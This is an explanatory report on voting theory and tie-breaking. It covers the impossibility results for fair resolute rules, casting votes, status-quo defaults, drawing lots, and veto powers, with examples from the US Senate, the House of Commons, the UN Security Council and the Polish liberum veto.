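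One profile shows why requiring efficiency and requiring a full ranking lead to the same condition. Suppose a prime number *q* divides *n* and is no larger than *m*. All the voters put the same *q* options at the top, in an order that rotates from one voter to the next, and rank the remaining options below them in one fixed order. Rotating the names of the top *q* options gives the same set of ballots, so a fair rule's result must stay the same too. But an efficient rule has to choose one of those *q* options, and the rotation moves every one of them. The rotation would also change any full ranking of the *m* options.

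The table applies both tests to small groups.

| Voters | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No rule | Only inefficient rules | No rule | Only inefficient rules |
| 3 | Efficient rule | No rule | Only inefficient rules | Only inefficient rules |
| 4 | No rule | Only inefficient rules | No rule | Only inefficient rules |
| 5 | Efficient rule | Efficient rule | Efficient rule | No rule |
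| 6 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| 7 | Efficient rule | Efficient rule | Efficient rule | Efficient rule |

An efficient rule requires that *n* have no prime factor less than or equal to *m*. With three options, only a third of whole numbers qualify, and with ten, fewer than a quarter do. Accepting an inefficient rule helps little. Bubboloni and Gori report a 2015 result by Campbell and Kelly that when there are more options than voters, any fair resolute rule that exists without meeting this stricter condition has flaws even worse than inefficiency.

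The problem is worse when voters can rank only some of the candidates. In the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City, voters could rank up to five of 13 candidates, and Xia shows that no anonymous, neutral and resolute rule existed for that election, whatever the exact turnout. Suppose every voter names only one candidate, as the rules allowed, and the candidates form a group of seven and a group of six, with equal support within each group. This is possible at any turnout of 30 or more, because every such number is a multiple of seven plus a multiple of six. Rotating the names within each group then moves all 13 candidates without changing the count. Nearly a million New Yorkers were never going to vote this way, and the theorem shows only that a fair rule must fail for some possible set of votes, not that it will fail in an actual election.

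### How much unfairness is enough

A group that needs an answer every time can give up only some anonymity. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees and require the rule to treat people alike only within each one. The rule must still treat all options alike and be efficient. Such a rule exists exactly when the greatest common divisor of the subcommittees' sizes shares no divisor above 1 with *m*!, where *m* is the number of options.

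The table has no rule for six voters and three options. Dividing the voters into two groups of three doesn't help, because the group sizes have a common divisor of 3, which divides 3! = 6. Groups of four and two fail as well, because their common divisor, 2, also divides 6. Setting one person apart from the other five does work, because the greatest common divisor of 1 and 5 is 1. Singling out one member works for a committee of any size and any number of options, which is some theoretical support for giving a committee a president. The theorem doesn't require that person to have much power, only to be distinguishable from the rest, so that no exchange of ballots can cancel out a renaming of the options.

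### Ties that the ballots can settle

Many ties can be broken while treating all voters and options alike. Suppose four people choose among a, b and c by plurality, the rule that picks the option with the most first places. One ballot reads a, b, c, another reads a, c, b, and two read b, a, c. Options a and b tie with two first places each, but their positions differ, because swapping their names would leave two ballots reading a, b, c instead of one. A tie-break can use that difference to choose between them.

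Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, proposes breaking ties by using the ranking that more voters submitted than any other. Here that ranking is b, a, c, so b wins. One could argue that a should win instead, since a never comes last and b does once. Both tie-breaks are fair in the technical sense of satisfying anonymity and neutrality, so people who accept those conditions can still disagree about which winner is better.

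The proposal matters most in large electorates. Xia lets an adversary choose how each voter leans, from a limited set of possibilities, and then draws every vote at random and independently. With *n* voters and at least three options, the usual tie-breaks, a fixed order of the options or the ranking of one chosen voter, violate anonymity or neutrality with a probability that can shrink as slowly as 1/√*n*. For many common rules, under fairly mild conditions, the most-popular-ranking method improves this to *n* raised to the power −*m*!/4, where *m* is the number of options. With three options that power is −1.5, so a hundredfold increase in voters divides the risk by about 1,000 instead of about 10. With only two options the method can't improve on the usual tie-breaks, because an equal split contains no further information. The chance of a tie then falls as 1/√*n* if each voter is equally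 likely to choose either option.

In *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, Xia calls a profile problematic for a given rule if no way of breaking the rule's ties there could satisfy anonymity, neutrality and resoluteness together. A most equitable tie-break satisfies all three at every other profile. Xia proves that any anonymous and neutral rule has one when ballots and decisions are rankings or sets of options. This was not obvious, because a fair choice at one profile could have prevented a fair choice at another.

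A profile is problematic if none of the rule's tied winners keeps its name under every renaming that leaves the same set of ballots. If at least one does, the tie-break can choose it. In Ana and Ben's example, a and b tie under plurality, but only c keeps its name, so no fair tie-break is available. In the four-voter example, no option can be renamed without changing the ballots, so the tie-break can choose either of the tied options.

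To break ties consistently, the rule must treat profiles that differ only in the options' names as one case. Listing all such cases in advance is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of options. Xia instead fixes an arbitrary order of names and, for each profile as it arises, finds the renaming that puts its ballot counts first in that order. The rule picks a winner in the renamed profile, then translates it back to its original name. The arbitrary order favours no option because the renamed profile doesn't depend on the original names. When voters submit full rankings, a computer can do this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

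### What the votes determine and what somebody must add

Feys treats tie-breaking more generally, so the same theorems cover elections, chess tournaments and football leagues. A tie-break takes the standings, in which some options may be level, and any other information it is allowed to use, such as ballots or match results. It must produce a ranking with no ties that keeps the order of any options the standings already separate.

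Feys sorts the options into blocks, with two options sharing a block if some renaming turns one into the other without changing the standings or the other information. An option that stays fixed in Xia's test has a block to itself. If any block contains more than one option, no tie-break can treat the options equally and still rank them without ties. Feys calls this equal treatment "anonymity", but it is neutrality in this report's terms because it concerns the options rather than the voters.

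The information determines the blocks, which are the forced part of a tie-break. Feys calls the rest the completion. It consists of an order within each block and an order among blocks that are level in the standings. He proves that every tie-break that keeps the members of each block next to one another in the final ranking corresponds to exactly one completion. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every conceivable tie-break, but it does cover many used in practice. A league that compares points, then goal difference, then the result between the two teams, and finally draws lots uses up the available information before it turns to chance.

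Only part of the completion is arbitrary, although Feys regards all of it that way and describes such systems as "honest until forced to be arbitrary". In one of his examples, eight voters rank four options, with two voters submitting each of these ballots: a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; a, b, d, c; and b, a, d, c. All four options start out tied. The blocks are {a, b} and {c, d}, which allow eight strict rankings, and Feys considers none of the eight better justified than the others. But every voter ranks both a and b above both c and d, so the four rankings that put c and d on top contradict a unanimous preference.

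Only part of the completion is therefore arbitrary. Ballots can give good reasons for ranking one block above another, but not for ranking options within a block. When the four siblings split evenly over the buyer's offer, sell and keep belong to the same block, so something other than the votes has to decide between them.

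## Ways of settling a tie, and whom each favours

When Ana and Dev vote to sell the house and Ben and Carla vote to keep it, the siblings can settle the tie in several ways. They can agree beforehand that a tie means no sale, give someone a casting vote, or toss a coin. They can bring in a fifth voter or vote again next week. They can also agree that a sale goes ahead unless a majority objects, so that silence counts as consent.

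No rule for an even split can be anonymous, neutral and resolute, so each way of settling one has a drawback. A coin toss is not deterministic, so the same votes can produce different decisions. The table shows how often each sibling would get his or her way if all four voted independently and were equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Device | What it gives up | Chance of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|
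| A tie means no | Neutrality | 87.5% when voting no, 50% when voting yes |
| Ana has a casting vote | Anonymity | 87.5% for Ana, 62.5% for each of the others |
| A coin toss | Determinism | 68.75% for everyone |
| A fifth voter | Nothing, but the group has changed | 68.75% for all five |
| A second ballot | The guarantee of a decision | Depends on who changes their mind |
| Silence means consent, so a tie means yes | Neutrality | 87.5% when voting yes, 50% when voting no |

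For the four siblings, the average is 68.75% under every tie-breaking method that always produces a decision. Any such method pleases two of them when there is a tie, and the choice of method only determines which two.

### A fixed default

If the justices of the US Supreme Court divide equally, the lower court's judgment stands by default. In May 2025 they divided four to four, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett taking no part, over whether a Catholic online school in Oklahoma could be a publicly funded charter school. Oklahoma's supreme court had ruled against the school, so the school lost. The same split would have let the school open if that court had ruled in its favour.

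This default complicates Hobbes's claim that an equal vote among judges absolves an accused man but can never condemn him. The claim holds at a trial if the accused goes free unless the judges convict him. But if a man appeals against a conviction and the appeal judges divide equally under the Supreme Court's rule, he remains convicted. Hobbes could reply that the lower court condemned him and the divided court merely failed to release him. That is true, but it means that the effect of an equal vote depends on whether the man already stood convicted.

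The same goes for his claim that a tied vote on whether to act now amounts to an order for delay. Delay sometimes decides the question. If the siblings tie on Thursday over whether to accept an offer that lapses on Friday, delaying means refusing it.

### Which mistakes a default prevents

A default also changes which mistakes a group makes. Suppose a builder proposes a repair to the roof, and each of the four siblings independently has a 0.6 probability of judging correctly whether it will work. They reject the proposal if they tie.

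A good proposal passes only if at least three siblings recognise it as good, which has probability 0.1296 + 0.3456 = 0.475. A bad proposal passes only if at least three mistake it for a good one, which has probability 0.0256 + 0.1536 = 0.179, so it fails with probability 0.821. When good and bad proposals are equally common, the siblings decide correctly with probability 0.648 on average, the same as with a coin toss. With the default, they approve fewer bad repairs than with the coin but reject more good ones.

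If a share *g* of all proposals are good, the group's accuracy is

0.821 − 0.346*g* when a tie rejects, and 0.475 + 0.346*g* when a tie accepts.

With *g* = 0.3, these come to about 0.72 and 0.58. A default of rejection therefore suits a group that mostly receives bad proposals.

Counting a tie as a no also suits a group for which a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no. Suppose that convicting an innocent man is *k* times as bad as freeing a guilty one. A tie among equally reliable judges is no evidence either way, so they should convict on a tie only if the probability of guilt before the vote was above *k*/(*k* + 1), or about 0.91 when *k* is 10.

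This argument also applies to majority votes. If each judge is right with probability 0.6, each vote in the majority's lead for conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A three-to-one vote to convict multiplies them by 2.25, and a unanimous vote of four by about 5. Starting from even odds, neither vote brings the odds of guilt to ten to one. Anyone who defends Hobbes's rule for a tied court because wrongful convictions are so bad therefore has a reason to require more than a bare majority to convict.

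### The wording of the motion

Many bodies have a rule that a tied motion fails. This favours whatever happens when the motion fails, which isn't always that things stay as they are. Suppose the siblings must choose between slate and tiles before the roofer starts on Monday, and they agree that if a motion for one material fails, they will use the other. If the votes split evenly, they get tiles when Ana moves "that we use slate" and slate when Ben moves "that we use tiles", even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

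If each voter is equally likely to choose either material, the one named in the motion wins in 5 of the 16 possible profiles and the other wins in 11. A chair who wants tiles is therefore more likely to get them by putting slate to the vote.

The wording of a motion matters less when something outside the meeting determines what happens after a tie. If a motion to refuse the buyer's offer ties and fails, the house is still unsold, because nobody has accepted the offer. Wording also makes no difference under Hobbes's rule for trials, since the accused goes free whether the judges tie on condemning him or on absolving him.

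In the British House of Commons, the Speaker votes only to break ties and by convention follows Speaker Denison's rule, which is to vote for further debate where possible and otherwise to leave things as they are. The rule developed from a tied vote in 1867 on fellowships at Trinity College, Dublin. John Evelyn Denison, Speaker from 1857 to 1872, broke the 108–108 tie by voting against the motion, on the grounds that any decision needed the approval of a majority.

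Under this rule, the chair's vote depends on what the motion would do, so it is often an aye. The chair voted aye in 17 of 26 tied votes between 1860 and 2025. On 10 November 1976, the Commons twice tied 310–310 on motions to disagree with House of Lords changes to a bill on dock work. The Speaker voted aye both times because disagreeing kept the bill in its existing form. A rule that every tied motion fails would have favoured the Lords' changes.

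Denison's rule works through one person's vote, but it gives up neutrality rather than anonymity, because any Speaker who follows it should vote the same way, whatever they think of the bill.

### A casting vote without instructions

No such convention binds the vice president of the United States, who presides over the Senate and may vote only when its vote is tied. According to Ballotpedia's *Tie-breaking votes cast by vice presidents in the Senate*, 38 vice presidents had cast 309 such votes by 21 January 2026. Kamala Harris cast the most, 33, and twelve vice presidents never cast one.

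The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025) records a 50–50 split on 1 July 2025 over whether to pass H.R. 1, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Vice President JD Vance used this freedom to vote yes, and the bill passed. Under Speaker Denison's rule, the chair would have voted no at this final stage and the bill would have failed.

Since a tied motion fails in the Senate, a vice president who opposes one can stay away. George H. W. Bush, in 1986, was the last to break a tie by voting no. Yet in January 2026 Vance travelled to the Capitol and, as Rimmer, Barrett and Raju (2026) report in *Senate GOP shields Trump from limits to his war powers in Venezuela*, cast the tie-breaking vote that derailed a measure requiring congressional approval for further military force in Venezuela. A tie would have stopped a motion to advance the measure, so his vote could make a difference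 only on a motion directed against it. The wording of the question therefore mattered here too.

Senators can also decide whether a tie arises, and so whether the vice president gets to vote. According to WGBH's *Pence becomes first VP to break Senate tie over Cabinet nomination* (2017), Senate leaders from the party opposed to the president have usually avoided votes that might tie. Dan Quayle faced a Senate led by the other party and therefore never had a chance to vote. Other leaders have forced ties to make the vice president cast an unpopular vote. In 1832, some supporters of Vice President John C. Calhoun abstained to create a tie over Martin Van Buren's nomination as minister to Britain, and Calhoun voted against his own president's choice.

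Some chairs, unlike the vice president, vote as members and then vote again to break a tie. Mohammed Bedjaoui, president of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, did this in 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's answer, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), records a seven-to-seven split on its central paragraph. According to that paragraph, such threat or use would generally be unlawful, but the Court could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Bedjaoui had voted for the paragraph, and he used his casting vote to adopt it.

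The seven judges who voted against the central paragraph did not agree with one another. Three had also voted against the finding that international law contained no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, while the other four had voted for it. A judge could therefore vote against the central paragraph because it allowed too much or because it forbade too much. If the tie had defeated the paragraph, the Court would have given no answer on the point. Instead, the casting vote carried it, and the Court formally stated that it could not decide, which is close to what Hobbes meant by a mute representative.

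According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Legality of Nuclear Weapons*, the opinion had little impact. The narrow vote may not be the reason, since advisory opinions aren't binding and nuclear-armed states had much to lose from a clearer ban.

### Lots, extra voters and second ballots

Drawing lots favours no member and no option, so nobody gains by rewording the motion. On 4 January 2018 officials in Virginia drew lots to fill a seat in the House of Delegates, the lower house of the state's legislature. David Yancey, a Republican, and Shelly Simonds, a Democrat, had each received 11,608 votes. An official drew Yancey's name from a bowl, and the Republicans kept a majority of 51 to 49. If Simonds's name had been drawn, the chamber would have been split 50 to 50.

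Neither candidate could complain that the draw was biased, but nothing about the votes explained why Simonds lost, since the same votes could have elected her.

Canada settles tied elections in several ways. In Ontario and New Brunswick, the returning officer, who runs the election in a constituency, has a casting vote. Nova Scotia and Prince Edward Island draw lots, and a tie in a federal election leads to a new election. In Britain, after a tied by-election at Helston in 1866, Parliament for a time allowed both candidates in a tied election to take seats. This works for seats because a parliament can make room for one more member, but it can't help the siblings decide whether to sell the house, since they can't do both.

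A new election treats everyone alike, but it breaks the tie only if someone votes differently. In Quebec's 1994 general election, the two leading candidates in Saint-Jean tied with 16,536 votes each. Six weeks later, voters returned to the polls and elected Roger Paquin by 532 votes. In a large electorate, some people will almost certainly change their minds or stay at home, but a small group, such as four siblings with firm views, may tie every time they vote.

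The interval between ballots also gives people time to apply pressure. Five Republican senators supported the Venezuela measure in a first procedural vote, but Rimmer and colleagues describe how two of them changed sides within a week, after calls from the president and the secretary of state and promises about future military action. A second ballot therefore favours whoever has more to offer or threaten. Some of this pressure is ordinary persuasion, and it can improve a decision if people learn something relevant between the votes.

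A fifth voter settles the siblings' tie, provided that all five vote. It makes no difference whether the newcomer always votes or votes only on ties. When four people all vote, the margin is even, so any majority leads by at least two votes and one more vote cannot overturn it. An outside chair with a casting vote therefore has the same power as an ordinary fifth member. Likewise, when all 100 senators vote, the vice president's casting vote has the same effect as a 101st senator's vote.

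A full member and a chair who votes only on ties are no longer equivalent when someone is absent. If three siblings vote two to one, the full member could side with the minority and create a tie, but the chair could not. Whoever chooses the newcomer may also decide the result. If everyone knows that Aunt Ruth wants to sell, inviting her to break the siblings' tie amounts to accepting the offer.

### When silence means consent

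The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviews changes to electricity tariffs, the published prices and terms for companies' services. A proposed change normally takes effect after 60 days unless the commission stops it, so a tied vote lets it through.

In September 2021, with one of its five seats empty, the commission divided two to two on a proposal from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. PJM wanted to narrow a rule that imposed minimum prices on subsidised power plants in its auctions, and its new tariff took effect. In October the commissioners divided two to two over a new electricity trading arrangement in the Southeast. The two who had supported PJM's proposal were now the two opposed, and this tariff also took effect.

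The rule was anonymous but not neutral. It favoured the companies that had filed the proposals, not either pair of commissioners. A tie had the effect of approving a change, although Hobbes assumed that a tie leaves a body mute and unable to act.

Some groups apply the same principle to individuals. Suppose Dev writes to his siblings that he will accept the offer on Thursday unless at least three of the four object. He needs only one other sibling to agree, or to forget to read the message. This may be sensible for routine business that nobody wants to meet about, but for the sale of a house it gives too much weight to unread messages.

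### What makes a tie-break "robust"

Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, propose a test that a casting vote passes and a fixed default fails. It uses each member's responsiveness, meaning their chance of getting their way. The test compares a rule with its inverse, which always makes the opposite decision. A member with a responsiveness of 0.4 under a rule would have 0.6 under its inverse. A rule fails if nobody's responsiveness is above one half, because every member would then do at least as well under the inverse.

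People who choose a rule rarely know how they will vote in future, so the test covers every possible pattern of votes, or profile. A rule is robust if, under every probability distribution over profiles, at least one member has a responsiveness above one half. It is weakly robust if, under every distribution, at least one member has a responsiveness of one half or more.

Suppose that half the time Ana and Dev vote yes while Ben and Carla vote no, and the other half of the time all four vote the opposite way. Every vote ties. If a tie means no, each sibling gets his or her way exactly half the time. Nobody has a responsiveness above one half, so the rule is only weakly robust. If Ana has a casting vote, she and Dev always get their way, so at least one person has a responsiveness above one half.

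To see why a casting vote passes under every distribution, give each member *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that is zero or more. Write each vote *v*ᵢ and the group's decision *d* as +1 or −1, as before. A weighted majority rule gives *d* the same sign as the weighted sum of the votes. If that sum is never zero, then on every profile

*d* × (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) > 0.

The left side is the weight of the winners minus the weight of the losers. The winners therefore always hold more than half the weight, and the members' weighted average responsiveness is above one half under any distribution, so at least one member's responsiveness must be above one half.

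When Ana is one of the four voters, her casting vote has the same effect as giving her a weight of 2 and the others 1 each. The total is 5, so no tie is possible. Nakada and colleagues also prove the converse, that every robust rule is a weighted majority rule without ties. A majority rule with a fixed default gives all voters equal weight, so they can tie when their number is even. The side favoured by the default then wins with only half the weight, which is enough for weak robustness but not for robustness.

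With an even number of members, no anonymous rule is robust. Nakada and colleagues conclude that a group must give up either anonymity or robustness, and they sort legislatures by which one they give up. They list the US Senate and the Australian House of Representatives among those with a casting vote, and the British House of Commons and the Australian Senate among those that keep the status quo. The two lower houses differ less than this suggests, because the Australian Speaker also follows a convention of preserving existing arrangements. The Australian Senate avoids a casting vote because its president already votes as a senator, and a second vote would give the president's state more influence than the others.

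The choice is also less stark if an outside chair holds the casting vote, because the chair is in effect a fifth voter. If the chair counts as a member, simple majority rule among the five is both anonymous and robust, so the trade-off applies only to a group that can't add anyone.

Robustness is a weak reason to prefer a casting vote to a fixed default. A rule passes the test if at least one person does better than even, so a rule under which Ana decides everything would also pass. In the example where every vote ties, her casting vote raises her own and Dev's chances by reducing Ben's and Carla's to zero, while the fixed default gives all four an equal chance. The fixed default also satisfies as many people as possible on every profile, so no other rule could raise one sibling's responsiveness without lowering another's.

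The test is more useful against rules that let a minority win. Suppose a committee of nine needs six votes to pass a motion, and every vote is five to four in favour, with the five drawn at random each time. Every motion fails, so each member gets their way only four times in nine on average. Everyone would do better if the motions passed, so the two-thirds rule fails even the weak test.

### The case for an even number

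Some bodies have an even number of members on purpose. In a committee of four with two equal blocs, a motion needs support from both, whereas in a committee of five, a bloc of three can decide everything alone. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Enforcement action takes four votes, so neither party's commissioners can punish the other party's candidates by themselves.

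The argument depends more on the blocs being equal than on the number of members being even. A majority of four in a body of six can ignore the other two members as easily as a majority of three in a body of five can. In a large body whose members vote independently, an even number hardly matters, because needing 51 votes out of 100 is much like needing 51 out of 101.

The default outcome of a tie also gives one of two equal blocs a stronger bargaining position. If a tie means that the house stays unsold, Ben and Carla already have what they want, so Ana and Dev must offer them something better, perhaps a larger share of the price. At the Federal Election Commission, the default helps whoever is under investigation, since a three-to-three vote means no enforcement.

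Both sides have more reason to agree when neither likes the default. *How a midterm tie gets settled in the case of the Senate* (Pergram, 2026) treats the US Senate's 50–50 splits after the 2000 and 2020 elections as guides to how the parties might negotiate power-sharing after another tie. Each time, the leaders agreed to divide committee seats equally. They also agreed on a tie-break for committees, which allowed a bill to be brought to the full Senate if a committee tied on it. The vice president's casting vote still gave one party control of the chamber, so the two sides did not bargain as equals.

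Hobbes's objection to even-numbered bodies is strongest when waiting is dangerous. The Federal Election Commission can leave a complaint unresolved without immediate disaster, but a war council that splits equally over whether to retreat may lose the army. An even number is therefore a reasonable choice for a body whose main task is to restrain the use of power, as long as its members can accept what happens by default when a vote is tied. If a tied motion fails and the body is divided into two equal blocs, each of which always votes as a unit, each bloc can veto anything the other proposes.

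## Vetoes and the power to act

What a group can do depends on which sets of members can pass a proposal, called winning coalitions. For Ana, Ben and Carla under majority rule, the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the full trio. With Dev as a fourth voter, majority rule requires three yeses. But if Ana and Dev always vote together, and so do Ben and Carla, the siblings can sell the house only when all four agree.

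A person has a veto if they belong to every winning coalition. None of the three siblings belongs to all four of those winning coalitions, so none has a veto. If a sale instead needs approval from Ana and at least one other sibling, the winning coalitions are Ana and Ben, Ana and Carla, and all three. Ana then has a veto because she belongs to each of them, but she can't approve a sale alone. If all three siblings have a veto, the only winning coalition is all three together. Hobbes called such a body no representative.

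### Coleman's measure

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure the power of a body to act. A body of *n* members has 2ⁿ possible sets of yes voters, from nobody to everybody. If *W* of those sets are winning coalitions, the body's power to act is

*A* = *W* / 2ⁿ.

This is also the chance that a proposal passes if every member is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the others.

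| Body | Winning coalitions | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, majority rule | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |
| Four members, majority rule, a tie fails | 5 of 16 | 5/16 |
| Three members, each with a veto | 1 of 8 | 1/8 |

On this scale, Hobbes's two bad cases, ties and vetoes, differ only in degree, but the difference grows with the size of the body. A body of 100 that decides by majority has a power to act of about 0.46, close to that of an odd-numbered body. If each of the 100 members has a veto, the power to act falls to 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Adding members makes ties rarer and individual vetoes far more obstructive, so Hobbes had some reason to judge vetoes more harshly.

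A higher power to act isn't always better, because it measures only how easily a body can depart from its default. If tied proposals passed, the score for four siblings would rise from 5/16 to 11/16, and a body that approved everything would score 1.

Coleman also defined two measures of each member's power. The power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if that member switched to no. The power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if that member switched to yes. Under majority rule, each of three siblings scores 1/2 on both. When each has a veto, the power to prevent action rises to 1 and the power to initiate it falls to 1/7.

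### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, and a decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favor. Five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each have a veto. The other ten serve limited terms and have no veto.

Without the vetoes, every coalition of nine or more members would win. Adding up C(15, *k*) for *k* from 9 to 15 gives 9,949 winning coalitions out of 32,768 possible ones, or 30.4%. With the vetoes, a winning coalition must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. There are 2¹⁰ − (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) = 848 such coalitions, or 2.6% of the total.

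The vetoes reduce even a permanent member's power to initiate action, from 13.2% to 2.7%, because any of the other four permanent members can now block its proposals. Its power to prevent action rises from 30.2% to 100%.

The 2.6% figure assumes that members vote independently, that each votes yes half the time, and that any vote other than a yes is a no. But a permanent member can let a proposal through by abstaining. If each member still votes yes half the time, but a permanent member that doesn't vote yes is as likely to abstain as to vote no, the chance that a proposal passes rises to 11.1%. The assumption of independence is harder to correct, because diplomats negotiate a draft before they put it to the vote. Despite the veto, the Council has adopted more than 2,700 resolutions.

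The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had a worse arrangement, in which every member of its Council could block action. The Council grew from eight members to fifteen by 1936, so its power to act fell from 1/256 to 1/32,768. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes the result as gridlock. It also explains that the UN's founders kept five vetoes because the League had struggled without the United States, and the great powers would not join a body that could commit their armies against their will. At the founding conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter to show delegates what defeating the veto would mean.

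SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives totals up to 7 April 2026. Since then, Russia and China have jointly vetoed one draft and Russia has vetoed another alone, bringing the total to 323 vetoes by the end of October 2026.

| Permanent member | Vetoes |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 158 |
| United States | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 |
| China | 23 |
| France | 18 |

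Together they blocked only 265 proposals, because several members can veto the same one. Two more proposals, both about appointing a Secretary-General, failed in private meetings whose records don't identify who vetoed them. Other lists give different totals, partly because some, including the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, also count vetoes of single paragraphs.

A veto often blocks a proposal that nearly every other member supports. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists 28 proposals that failed with fourteen votes in favor and one against. The United States cast the opposing vote on 24 of them.

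These figures leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain, but they do show that blocked action is concentrated on particular subjects. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2026) counts 59 drafts and three amendments on peace and security that vetoes blocked between 2000 and April 2026. All 62 concerned 18 situations, and the civil war in Syria alone accounts for 18 of the drafts. Hobbes's warning that such a body falls mute "in cases of the greatest consequence" fits this record better than his claim that it is no representative.

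The Security Council's failure to adopt a resolution can itself have consequences. On 30 October 2026 it voted on two drafts on Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975 and where the UN had kept a peacekeeping mission for 35 years. The American draft would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the mission in April 2027. The Russian draft would have extended the mission until October 2027. *Russia blocks US resolution on Western Sahara* (UA.News) reports that the American draft received eleven votes in favour, one against and three abstentions, but Russia vetoed it. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the Russian draft then received only three votes in favour, with one against and eleven abstentions, leaving the mission's mandate to expire the next day.

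Russia had asked for another year, but it blocked a draft that would have extended the mission by six months, so there was no extension at all. Russia may still have preferred this outcome to endorsing Morocco's claim, but neither draft had proposed ending the mission at once.

### The liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth took the veto much further than the UN. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by calling out "I do not allow it." This *liberum veto*, or free veto, also cancelled everything the session had already passed. Historians usually credit its first use to Władysław Siciński, who in 1652, a year after Hobbes published *Leviathan*, refused to let a session run past its time limit.

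Between 1573 and 1763 about 150 Sejms met, and about a third passed no legislation, mostly because of the veto. Failures became more common late in this period. Under Augustus II, who died in 1733, eight of eighteen sessions passed laws, while under his son Augustus III, who reigned for the next thirty years, only one session did.

The arrangement was fragile even if objections were rare. If each of 150 members independently has a 1% chance of objecting, there is only a 22% chance that nobody objects. Objections also didn't have to be sincere. Russia and Prussia paid deputies to break up sessions that threatened to strengthen the Commonwealth. Under majority rule, they would have had to win over about half the deputies to stop a law, but under the liberum veto they needed only one.

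The rule was probably not the only cause. The Sejm had sought unanimous agreement for generations before 1652, and it had usually managed to persuade or wear down the last objectors. This changed when great landowners and neighbouring states began to gain from a session's failure. The Poles could also avoid the veto, since a Sejm organised as a confederation decided by majority. The Four-Year Sejm did so, and its constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the liberum veto. Within five years Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of the country.

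### What unanimity protects

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended unanimity as the standard against which to judge other rules. As in the Rae-Taylor theorem, people choose a rule before they know which questions will come up, but here the best rule is the one that minimizes the combined burden of being overruled and reaching agreement. The expected harm from being overruled falls as a decision requires more yes votes, and disappears when it requires everyone's. The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the number of votes required, fastest near unanimity, because the last few members can hold out for better terms.

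Here is an example with invented figures. Each of the four siblings is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. If the proposal needs *K* yeses to pass, Ana is overruled when she opposes it and at least *K* of the other three support it. The chance of this is 7/16 when one yes is enough, 1/4 when two are needed, 1/16 for three and zero for four. Suppose the time spent reaching agreement costs her £20, £60, £180 and £540 respectively. The last three columns give her expected total cost for three sizes of loss.

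| Yeses required | Cost of agreeing | If being overruled costs £160 | If it costs £1,600 | If it costs £16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | £90 | £720 | £7,020 |
| 2 | £60 | £100 | £460 | £4,060 |
| 3 | £180 | £190 | £280 | £1,180 |
| 4 | £540 | £540 | £540 | £540 |

Ana should want any sibling to be able to go ahead with small repairs without the others' agreement. She should want a new boiler to need three yeses and the sale of the house to need all four. This calculation gives no general reason to prefer a bare majority.

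Requiring unanimity also changes what members offer one another. In the example of the three siblings, a sale is worth £50,000 to Ana, while Ben and Carla would each give up £5,000 to prevent it. If each sibling has a veto, Ana can get Ben and Carla to agree by paying them £10,000 each, and all three gain. Under majority rule, Ana needs only one of them, so she can pay Ben and leave Carla £5,000 worse off. If a change creates more value than it destroys, the people who gain can afford to compensate the people who lose, so requiring unanimity need not stop it.

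The weakness is that Ben, who knows the sale can't happen without him, may ask for £35,000 instead. If Carla does the same, their combined demands exceed what the sale is worth to Ana. Three people may still reach a deal, but 150 people who can't tell a sincere objection from a bluff probably won't. How much each side can demand also depends on what happens if they fail to agree.

Brian Barry gave a different objection in *Political Argument* (1965). He imagined five strangers in a railway carriage with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. If a ban needs everyone's consent, one smoker can fill the carriage with smoke, and if smoking needs everyone's consent, one non-smoker can prevent it. Either way, four people may have to put up with something they never agreed to. Buchanan and Tullock count the harm of being overruled by a decision, but people can also suffer because the group didn't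 make one. The calculation for Ana also leaves out the harm done when a good proposal fails.

Hobbes and the defenders of unanimity agree that the important cases are the hard ones. In the table, a veto is worth having because of the largest losses, whereas Hobbes thinks a body most needs to be able to act when the stakes are large. As with ties, the value of a veto depends on what happens if the body makes no decision. The case for a veto is good when a wrong decision would do lasting damage and waiting would not, but poor when waiting does the damage.

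### Distance between veto holders

Under Coleman's measure, every additional veto is equally obstructive. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that it also matters how far apart the veto holders' preferences are. He uses "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Policy is more stable when there are fewer alternatives that all veto players prefer to the status quo.

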